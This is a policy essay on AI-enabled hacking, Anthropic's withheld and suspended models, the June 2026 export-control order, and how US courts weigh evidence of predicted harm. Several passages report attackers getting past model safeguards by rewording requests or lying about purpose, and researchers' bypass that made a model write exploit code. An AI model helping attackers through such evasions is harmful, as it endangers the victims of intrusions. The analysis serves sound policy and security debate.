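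Investigators then have to rely on the attacker being careless. Dream found its archive online. Tenable reports that researchers at Palo Alto Networks discovered another operator, who used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, only because he had accidentally exposed his entire workspace. Victims usually cannot identify the model, since they see only what an attacker does on their network. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the company could describe what the agent had done but did not know which model powered it, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* later described the breach as involving OpenAI's models.

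The contrast between closed and open models is only partial. In more than 1,000 sessions with the hacker in Addis Ababa, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. He reworded the requests. For a month, the French-speaking activist used access stolen from paying customers, so the activity appeared to be theirs. Large open-weight models, meanwhile, need expensive hardware, and an attacker who rents access from a hosting company may leave records there.

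The table shows, with invented figures, how this could affect a count of incidents. In the second year, half of the attackers who used closed models switch to open-weight ones, perhaps because the closed models' safeguards have improved.

| | Attackers | Share who come to light | Known incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, closed models | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| Year 1, open-weight models | 100 | 2% | 2 |
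| Year 2, closed models | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Year 2, open-weight models | 200 | 2% | 4 |

Known incidents fall from 62 to 34, although the number of attackers stays the same. In the second year, two-thirds of attackers use open-weight models, but those models account for only 12% of known incidents. A government that waited for incidents would get the least evidence about the models that are hardest to control. It would also be most likely to act against whichever company searched most thoroughly for misuse and published its findings.

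Advocates of open weights can rightly reply that a government can still see whether hacking is getting worse, because stolen records and ransom demands come to light whichever model the attacker used. That is a good reason to spend more on security, but it does not help with a decision about a particular model, because total losses do not show which models contributed.

Saxe and Uren both accept that open-weight models are useful to attackers and conclude that governments should concentrate on defence. Uren calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He thinks the hacker in Addis Ababa could now do the same work with an open-weight model on his own computer. This objection to restricting closed models depends on how easily attackers can find a substitute, not on a lack of evidence of harm. It is weaker for a model well ahead of anything they can download.

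### A restriction based on tests

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and decided not to make it generally available, although no known attacker had used it. Selected organisations could use it through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and repair flaws in important software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presented the programme as a response to the model's striking ability at computer security tasks.

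In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that they worried less about the model's ability to find flaws than about its ability to turn them into complete attacks. AISI, an outside tester, broadly agreed that the model was more capable, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-stage attacks. None of these tests measured uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what attackers can already do.

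Outside experts disagreed about what should follow. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the think tank IAPS, urged policymakers to treat Mythos Preview as a national security risk requiring urgent action. Several practitioners told Reuters that the alarm was overblown. One person with early access said that AI had been finding more flaws than anyone could deal with for months or even years, and that the hard part was checking and fixing them. The same person conceded that the model needed less detailed instructions than earlier ones, which also lowers the barrier for attackers.

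Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, examined the two abilities separately. To measure how well models turn flaws into attacks, it combined about fifteen sets of tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal, partly because they had seen results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on the older tests.

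The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Defenders' successes with AI, like attackers', therefore lack a comparison. A test on curl came closer to supplying one. The maintainers had reportedly already searched this heavily audited software with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

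The stronger half of the evidence therefore concerned the ability that had worried Anthropic most. Even if the lead was only three months, limiting access gave defenders some time to repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic also planned to use the delay to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude model first, according to a statement quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison. He thought the risks credible and the trade-off reasonable. Limiting access put security teams outside the programme at a disadvantage. Saxe, who wants the best models to reach the companies that build defensive tools, considers that disadvantage too great.

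Anthropic reported in September that it had found no malicious hacking with Mythos or Fable, its most capable groups of models. It could have found none because the limits and safeguards worked, because the models were never much use to criminals, or because it missed the misuse. A restriction that works prevents the incidents that would have shown it was needed, so it is unfair to demand such incidents as proof that Anthropic was right.

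### Did anyone learn from the harm?

None of the incidents above appears to have led a government or a developer to restrict a model. After the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the victims, told the authorities and improved its detection of hacking. It kept developing and releasing models, arguing that defenders need the same abilities. It responded to the 2026 cases in much the same way. Taiwan's government issued guidelines and strengthened its monitoring.

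Test results had more effect on access. They led to Anthropic's own decision, and by early May the announcement of Mythos Preview had led the White House to consider rules on new releases. Axios reports that in August the Chinese developer Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. The US government took two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline in June, but Anthropic's September report lists no cyberattack that used either.

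A defender of the demonstrated-harm standard can say that it worked. The incidents showed attackers doing familiar things faster and more cheaply, and the sensible response is better passwords, faster patching and closer monitoring. CSIS argues for this kind of response and warns against building policy around speculative worst cases. The losses so far have been serious for the victims but bearable for society, and restricting Claude might have led the attackers who used it to switch to other tools.

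A critic can reply that if dozens of documented attacks are not enough, it is unclear what would be, since someone can point to the missing comparison in every case. In May 2026 Google announced that it had detected a major crime group using AI to find an unknown flaw and planning to exploit it on a mass scale. That is close to the "foreshock" that the blogger Scott Alexander proposed waiting for, and it does not seem to have triggered any restriction either. The defender's account is plausible for attacks as limited as these, but it would be more convincing from someone who had said beforehand what losses would justify more than bans and repairs.

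Learning from harm has only partly worked, even without restrictions. Anthropic got better at catching attackers and began publishing traces that others can use. Yet within a year, one state-sponsored group's methods had spread to criminals and lone activists. In 2026, attackers could still get past a model's safeguards by lying about the purpose of their work, as that group did in 2025. Uren doubts that any provider can solve this, because legitimate security testing looks the same as criminal hacking to anyone who does not know the user's intentions.

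## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models after learning that researchers had bypassed the safeguards on one of them. Neither the department nor Anthropic pointed to an attack that had used either model. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) calls the order the government's most significant intervention so far in an AI company's operations.

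### Eighteen days

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to advanced models, and specified that nothing in that part of the order authorised compulsory licensing of new models. But a later clause preserved agencies' existing powers, including the Commerce Department's control over exports.

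Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers to probe Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had approved the release.

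On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

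On 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5, as reported in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

### Two accounts of one weakness

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, revealed the weakness in a report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

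The fullest public account of the government's view comes from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes him as saying the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. But the company had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. It called the bypass narrow, meaning it unlocked one kind of behaviour rather than hacking in general, and described the flaws as minor and already known. It later tested less capable models on the same flaws. Several could find them, and every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7,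 could write the same demonstration.

This argument about marginal risk is strong for the flaws in the report. An American order cannot stop Chinese spies from using a Chinese model, so keeping them from Fable 5 achieves little if Kimi K2.7 can do the same work. But officials may have worried about what else the bypass could lead to. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, so a broad failure of those safeguards would be serious. Anthropic replied that no tester had found a bypass that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities, though it thought someone probably would eventually. It was important to know how likely a narrow bypass was to lead to a broad one, but neither side published an estimate.

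More than 80 security specialists sided with Anthropic, signing an open letter within two days that asked the government to lift the restrictions. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the order before a House committee, saying it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing body. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That finding makes the order harder to explain as a response to weak safeguards, though CAISI may have reached it only after the order.

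Officials may have had other reasons for the order. Semafor reports that they were concerned about Anthropic sharing Mythos with partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern would fit the letter's legal grounds better than the bypass does. Some observers suspected retaliation. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to keep the Pentagon from using them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell how much any of these motives mattered.

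### How little the law asks for

Lutnick used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department usually controls exports through public lists of goods and technologies, but it can also privately tell a single company that it needs a licence, in what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. The department has sent these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The power to notify companies "individually by specific notice" is in the part of the U.S. Code that begins with *§ 4812. Authority of the President*.

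One of the rules Lutnick cited concerns foreign military intelligence. The version published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which Kessler heads, allows a letter when there is an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence services in China, Russia or certain other countries will use an item or obtain it through someone else. The rule does not define an unacceptable risk. Officials do not have to show that the model has caused harm, that a foreign service has used or tried to use it, or that it would give such a service anything it could not get elsewhere.

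After a letter goes out, the bureau reviews licence applications with a "presumption of denial". This puts the burden of proof on the company, as the precautionary standard does, but the rule does not specify what evidence would be enough.

Reporters who saw the letter described its reasoning differently. Bloomberg wrote that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, while Reuters wrote that he cited the risk of use by foreign military intelligence. Both accounts can be right, because the letter cited a risk without giving the facts behind it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The paper also calls it odd that Lutnick used a rule about a few hostile countries to exclude nearly all foreigners. A defender of the order could answer that a spy can pose as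 a customer from a friendly country.

The Act includes something like a test of marginal risk. It requires the Commerce Secretary to create a process for judging whether a comparable foreign product is so widely available that an American control would be ineffective. Anthropic's test of Kimi K2.7 is relevant evidence for that judgment, at least for the tasks in Amazon's report. But the Act does not require such an assessment before a letter is sent.

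Lutnick also cited the U.S. Code's *§ 4817*, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Under the section, officials should identify such technologies through an interagency process that considers what other countries are developing and allows public comment. In Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had met the section's requirements. They also asked what "evidentiary thresholds" he had applied, which technical evaluations he had relied on, and whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities. Kessler later told the House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that this kind of letter did not need one.

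The law does not require the department to publish its reasons. The U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* makes information about licences and investigations confidential unless the Commerce Secretary decides that release is in the national interest. Congressional committees can obtain the information but face limits on what they may disclose. The next section of the Code exempts most decisions under the Act from the usual rules on public consultation and judicial review. A company therefore cannot use the ordinary procedure to ask a court to overturn an agency's decision as unsupported by the evidence. It can still argue that officials went beyond the Act or violated the Constitution.

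The main legal objection is that export controls do not cover remote use of a model. Harvard Law Review argues that someone who sends a prompt and receives an answer never obtains the model, and that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. Rozenshtein notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, because they had not traditionally covered it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June makes a similar argument about the limits of the Act. A court could accept this argument without examining whether Fable 5 was dangerous.

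The legal position is different for open-weight models. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest case of a technology that export law can cover, but the rules exempt widely disseminated software, according to the Harvard Law Review. A letter might therefore stop a developer from publishing weights, but it would probably have no effect once they were published.

### The case for speed and secrecy

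Writing a public rule can take months, while people can share a bypass online within hours. An export lawyer quoted in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that a fast, sweeping suspension is the conservative choice, because the government can stop access first and settle the technical merits later. Secrecy also has a purpose, because publishing the reasons could direct attackers to a weakness before the developer has fixed it, or reveal what American intelligence knows about foreign spies. Access can also do damage that is hard to undo, since a foreign laboratory can train its own model on the answers it collects.

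A temporary suspension needs less evidence than a permanent ban because it costs less. Suppose each day without the model costs its users $20 million, and each day with completely broken safeguards would cost attackers' victims $1 billion. If suspending the model prevents all of that harm, it is worthwhile when the chance that the safeguards are completely broken is above 2%. A single credible report could justify an estimate that high for a few days. If testing then lowers the chance to 1%, the expected harm falls to $10 million a day and the suspension should end.

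This argument justifies a pause with tests for ending it, but Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice" and included none. The government could also have explained its standard without revealing the bypass. Just Security suggests that the department should say what kind of threat it is addressing, what would remove it, and whether other models might face the same treatment.

A Commerce spokesman told Semafor that the government had worked diligently to resolve its concerns in just two weeks. By the end of June, Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The filter may be better than a lasting ban, but it does not show that the danger was real. According to Anthropic, weaker models will also do what the filter blocks.

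Lutnick's letter of 30 June left the standard just as unclear. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's analysis, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the letter lists Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter contained no criteria for doing so and no promise of a hearing or appeal.

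### A supporter of regulation asks for evidence

The administration was demanding a licence just after disclaiming compulsory licensing, and Anthropic was resisting even though it wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Earlier that month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block models that present unacceptable risks "in light of third-party assessment", with protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism. After the order, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

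Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by the leading developers. This is probably right if the standard is that nobody can get past a model's safeguards in any way, since the company suspects that no developer can currently meet it. But the government never stated its standard, and a rule that covered only models with the hacking ability of Mythos 5 would have affected far fewer releases.

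Some of Anthropic's arguments resemble those of people who demand demonstrated harm. It said that no bypass reported to it had led to a harmful result or provided uplift specific to Mythos. In April it had held back Mythos Preview without evidence of either kind. These positions are compatible because the company had extensive test results in April, and withholding a new model is less disruptive than recalling one from hundreds of millions of people. Still, a developer has an obvious interest in asking for more evidence when someone else decides. Kahn quotes a less sympathetic security researcher, who said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

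On 30 June Anthropic proposed a way to judge such evidence, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal would score a bypass on how much it lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The June bypass would presumably score low on the first two. The proposal would give governments a stated standard, although the companies it applies to are writing it. Because the first criterion compares a bypass with existing tools, the same bypass would also score lower each time other models improved.

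### The framework nobody has published

The 2 June executive order provided for more systematic evidence than a single report. It directed agencies to create classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency would use these tests to decide which models the voluntary scheme covers. Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

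The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was unclear even which models the framework covered. It reportedly exempts American open-weight models, and the administration was considering separate curbs on Chinese ones.

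Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, calls the arrangement "de facto licensing". The Center is a frequent critic of Trump, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had described the executive order in much the same way in June. Both point to OpenAI, which limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners on 26 June at the government's request. The administration reportedly cleared a general release on 8 July. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler made this connection when he told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route.

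A formal licensing law would normally tell developers what they had to prove and how to appeal. Developers who refuse to join the voluntary scheme risk another letter like Lutnick's, which requires much less evidence than the scheme's tests. Kessler expects the government to write more rules for releasing advanced models, but he told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

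## What US courts ask of a government that restricts on predicted harm

Courts largely do not apply their usual review of evidence to export-control letters like the one that took the two Claude models offline. They would scrutinize other restrictions more closely. If Congress, a state or a federal agency limited the release of open weights, a developer could sue, and a judge would have to decide how much evidence of danger the government needed. That would depend mainly on whether publishing weights counts as speech, because judges demand far more evidence for limits on speech, which the First Amendment protects, than for limits on ordinary products.

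### Are weights speech?

The argument began in the 1990s, when the State Department required Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, to get permission before publishing an encryption program. He sued, and in 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in his favour. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program people write and read, to explain ideas. It expressed no opinion on object code, the version a computer runs. The court then withdrew its decision so it could rehear the case, and the government settled. The ruling is not binding, though lawyers still cite it for the slogan "code is speech".

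Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are much more like object code. They are billions of numbers that tell a machine what to compute, and even a skilled engineer cannot learn what they mean by reading them. He allows for exceptions, since someone might publish weights as a protest against regulation, and a limit on weights might stop people from using a model at all, much as a ban on selling a video game would stop people from playing it. He thought the second exception mattered little because most people use models through the cloud. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) describes open-weight models as surging in popularity, which makes that reason less convincing now.

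The lawyer Michel Paradis takes the opposite view in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He describes a language model's weights as data that encode a huge body of human writing. Developers choose which writing goes in and how much each part counts, and the Supreme Court treats the curation of other people's speech as expression. Paradis argues that it doesn't matter whether anyone can read the weights, since nobody can read the etchings on a CD either. His argument covers only language models. He assumes that a model of protein folding gets whatever protection scientific data get, so some specialised biological models might be easier to restrict than chatbots.

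The comparison with a CD is weak because a model, unlike a disc, can produce text that nobody chose. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which Rozenshtein wrote with two other law professors, points out that ChatGPT might name Paul as the best Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI disagreed. The argument about curation is better. It would be strong against a law that told developers which political opinions their models may express, but it is weaker against a rule about weapons, since a developer whose model can help someone make a virus is rarely trying to express anything through that ability. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) also relies on the reader's right to information, which doesn't depend on what the developer meant.

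The most detailed guidance comes from *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes computer files for making guns with a 3D printer, and New Jersey made it a crime to send such files to residents without a manufacturer's licence. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. It reasoned that almost any act, even kicking someone in the shins, can teach people something about itself, so judges should look at the code's technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what, if anything, it communicates. The company lost because its complaint did not explain what its files were or how people used them, and it had declined an invitation to add the details.

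By these criteria, a researcher who shares a small model to illustrate a finding has a fair claim to be speaking, while a company that publishes a large model for businesses to run has a weak claim. Many releases serve both purposes, so a judge would have to look at the facts of each.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, likewise conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI. In the institute's summary, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), Mark describes the analysis as a starting point outside the team's expertise. Mark and Scher say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code, but the court left the question open. The Second Circuit later treated both source and object code as speech when programmers use them to communicate with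 each other. The comparison with object code therefore weakens the case for protecting open weights less than Mark and Scher, or Rozenshtein, suggest.

Mark, Scher and Vagle all consider the law unsettled and advise legislators to plan for the possibility that weights are speech. This advice is sensible because the amount of evidence required depends so heavily on whether weights are speech.

### From speculation to near certainty

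If model weights are not speech and Congress writes the rule itself, the government needs hardly any evidence to defend it in court. Judges ask only whether a legislator could rationally have thought the law would do some good. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court wrote that such a law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". People who want evidence of harm first would have to persuade Congress, because the courts would not require it.

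If weights are speech, but the government restricts them for reasons unrelated to the ideas they express, judges apply intermediate scrutiny. The leading case on predictions is *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), in which cable companies challenged a law that made them carry local television stations. Congress had predicted that many stations would otherwise be in serious financial trouble. The lead opinion required the government to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that the law would reduce them "in a direct and material way", but it accepted that legislators must sometimes forecast events without complete data. The Court sent the case back for more evidence and narrowly upheld the law three years later. It asked only whether Congress had drawn a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, not whether the prediction was correct.

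Strict scrutiny applies when a law restricts speech because of its content. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. California failed this test in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), after it banned the sale of violent video games to children. The state admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm, but cited *Turner* to argue that legislators could predict one from conflicting studies. The Court replied that *Turner* had applied a less demanding test. Because California bore the risk of uncertainty, "ambiguous proof will not suffice". This is close to the version of the demonstrated-harm standard that requires measured uplift, and a null result with a wide confidence interval would clearly be ambiguous proof.

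Courts are most demanding when the government tries to stop a particular publication in advance, which lawyers call a prior restraint. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Mark and Scher conclude that an order suppressing AI research would need hard evidence to pass this test, because nobody has demonstrated destruction by AI.

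The government did win one such case, in 1979, when a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The judge did not think the article would let just anyone build a bomb, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner. AI testers would call this probable uplift for a skilled attacker. He also reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would damage the freedom of the press, while wrongly allowing it could lead to a nuclear war that would destroy everything, including that freedom. Supporters of the precautionary standard make the same argument about open weights.

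The case is a weak precedent because no higher court ruled on the order. The government gave up after another newspaper published similar information, a problem that also arises in restricting open-weight models. The case also concerned the hydrogen bomb, whose destructiveness was not in doubt, whereas the destructive potential of a language model is the main thing in dispute.

The test a court applies to model weights may depend on how legislators define a dangerous model. A threshold based on a model's knowledge of biology takes account of what the model can say, so a court is more likely to call it content-based and apply strict scrutiny than it would with a threshold based on computing power. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because cost and computing power are poor guides to danger, but a better guide could be harder to defend in court. Paradis thinks that even laws based on a model's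 size should face strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher are more hopeful that judges will see safety tests as limits on conduct, though they concede a real chance that judges will not.

### Predictions that courts accepted

The Supreme Court has been more willing to trust predictions about national security, even when the law limits speech. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a human-rights group wanted to teach peaceful dispute resolution to the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Tamil Tigers, which the government had designated as terrorist organisations. Federal law made it a crime to train such groups. The government argued that even peaceful help frees resources for violence. The Court upheld the ban as applied to the lessons, without requiring the government to show that they would lead to any attack. It wrote that the government need not "conclusively link all the pieces in the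 puzzle" before judges give weight to its conclusions.

Mark and Scher see a parallel with open weights, because a downloadable model would also free attackers from some practical limits. They expect the argument to work better for biological weapons than for loss of control over AI, which some judges may find too abstract. But the comparison is looser than they suggest. The terrorist groups had already killed many people, so the only prediction was that help would add to the violence. The ban also applied to work done with or for named groups, and left people free to speak and publish independently. A developer who posts weights on a public website has no such relationship with an attacker.

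*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is more helpful to a cautious government. Congress had ordered the app's Chinese owner to sell it or leave the American market, partly because the Chinese government might obtain data on 170 million American users. The company objected that this had not happened. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, holding that even if China had not yet used the company to get the data, the government could reasonably infer from substantial evidence that China might. However, the justices had evidence of China's long efforts to collect data on Americans by other means, and they applied only intermediate scrutiny. The appeals court had upheld the law even assuming that strict scrutiny applied.

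These cases leave the rule in *Brown* in place, but they show that a judge who would reject ambiguous studies about video games may accept similar uncertainty about a foreign adversary or a terrorist group. A restriction on open weights could fall under either line of cases, because it concerns mass-casualty weapons but mostly burdens American developers and researchers who have nothing to do with such weapons.

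### Rules made by agencies

Congress usually leaves technical details to agencies, which need more evidence than Congress does and also need legal authority. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law. According to Hunton's *Major Questions Remain About the Major Questions Doctrine*, the justices were deeply split over the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress for some executive actions. Mark and Scher think the doctrine means that licensing AI models would need a new statute. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open weights.

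Once Congress authorizes an agency to act, the wording of the statute largely determines how much evidence the agency needs. Two old cases about chemicals show how widely the results can differ.

In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a limit on workers' exposure to benzene, which causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had lowered the limit from 10 parts per million to 1 because it assumed that no level was safe. Under the lead opinion, the statute required the agency to show first that the old limit more likely than not posed a "significant risk". A one-in-a-billion chance of death from a drink of water would clearly not be significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance from breathing petrol fumes significant. The agency did not need certainty, and could make cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists supported them.

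Four years earlier, in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, the federal appeals court in Washington had upheld cuts to the lead in petrol, although no single study proved that lead from cars was making people ill. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency act against fuel additives that "will endanger" public health. The court held that danger means a risk of harm, so the agency could act before anyone had proved the harm. It also held that the likelihood and size of a harm should be weighed together, so a small chance of a great harm can justify action, as can a large chance of a smaller one. The simple formula for when a restriction is worth having expresses this as p × H. In 1977 Congress endorsed the approach by rewriting parts of the Act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" people.

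Whatever statute an agency acts under, a court can normally overturn its rule if the rule is arbitrary and capricious. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court required agencies to look at the relevant data and explain how the facts led to their decision. The agency in that case had scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, and the Court held that it could not justify this merely by pointing to uncertainty. An official who refuses to regulate because the evidence is uncertain must therefore explain that choice too, at least when dropping an existing rule. However, the Court held in *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021) that the law imposes no general duty on agencies to commission studies.

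Before *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Now they decide for themselves what the statute means, though they still defer to agencies on facts. A judge could therefore accept an agency's estimate that a model adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, but would decide independently whether that chance is a "significant risk" under a statute that uses the term.

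### A licence for weights above a biology threshold

Suppose Congress lets the Commerce Department license the release of model weights that could help someone make a biological weapon. The department applies the rule to any model that, without its safeguards, matches the average expert on a test of practical virology. Developers may publish the weights of such a model only if they show that doing so is safe.

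The department defends its rule by citing the published uplift studies, in which models roughly quadrupled novices' odds of answering written biology questions correctly and trained biologists wrote better plans with a model than without one. A developer who wants to publish cites the laboratory trial's null result in reply, and adds that nobody has documented a mass-casualty attack that used AI. The table gives a rough judgement of how the rule would fare.

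| Test | When a court would use it | Likely result for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Weights are not speech, and Congress itself sets the threshold | Upheld, even without the studies |
| Arbitrary and capricious | Weights are not speech, and the department sets the threshold | Upheld if the department deals openly with the null result |
| "May endanger", as with lead | The statute uses precautionary wording | Upheld |
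| "Significant risk", as with benzene | The statute requires such a finding | Uncertain |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Weights are speech, but the rule is not about their content | Uncertain |
| Strict scrutiny | Weights are speech, and the rule depends on their content | Probably struck down, unless the judge defers on national security |
| Test for prior restraints | The government seeks an order against one publication | Struck down |

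The department would have to reconcile a restriction with some of the government's earlier statements. NTIA found in 2024 that there was too little evidence to restrict open weights. The Commerce Department's January 2025 export rules for AI did not require a license for published weights because their benefits "currently outweigh the risks", as quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*. An agency may change its mind, but it has to give a fuller explanation if its new policy contradicts its earlier findings. The word "currently" and the progress of models since then would help the department explain the change.

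A finding of significant risk would be harder to support. A later analysis of the laboratory trial estimated about an 85% chance that AI helped at all. That makes some help more likely than not, but it doesn't establish a significant risk. The department could cautiously use the upper end of the trial's interval, a 2.6-fold increase in success, as regulators of chemicals sometimes do. It would still have to estimate the risk to the public from novices' success in a laboratory. If a model added 0.3 percentage points to the yearly chance of an outbreak that killed 10 million people, each person's yearly risk of death would rise by about 1 in 270,000, which is far from both of the Court's examples. The benzene test was designed for a steady danger to workers, and it offers little guidance on a small chance that millions die at once.

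Under intermediate scrutiny, the department's case is probably weakest on the second half of the *Turner* test. The studies and expert opinion might support a reasonable inference that the danger is real, especially after the TikTok case. But the department must also show that licensing would directly and materially reduce the danger. If people can already download models above the threshold, or will soon get them from China, the rule may inconvenience Americans without reducing the danger. A developer could make this argument without disputing the uplift studies. The department's best answer is that a model well above those already available would add a danger that the rule could still prevent.

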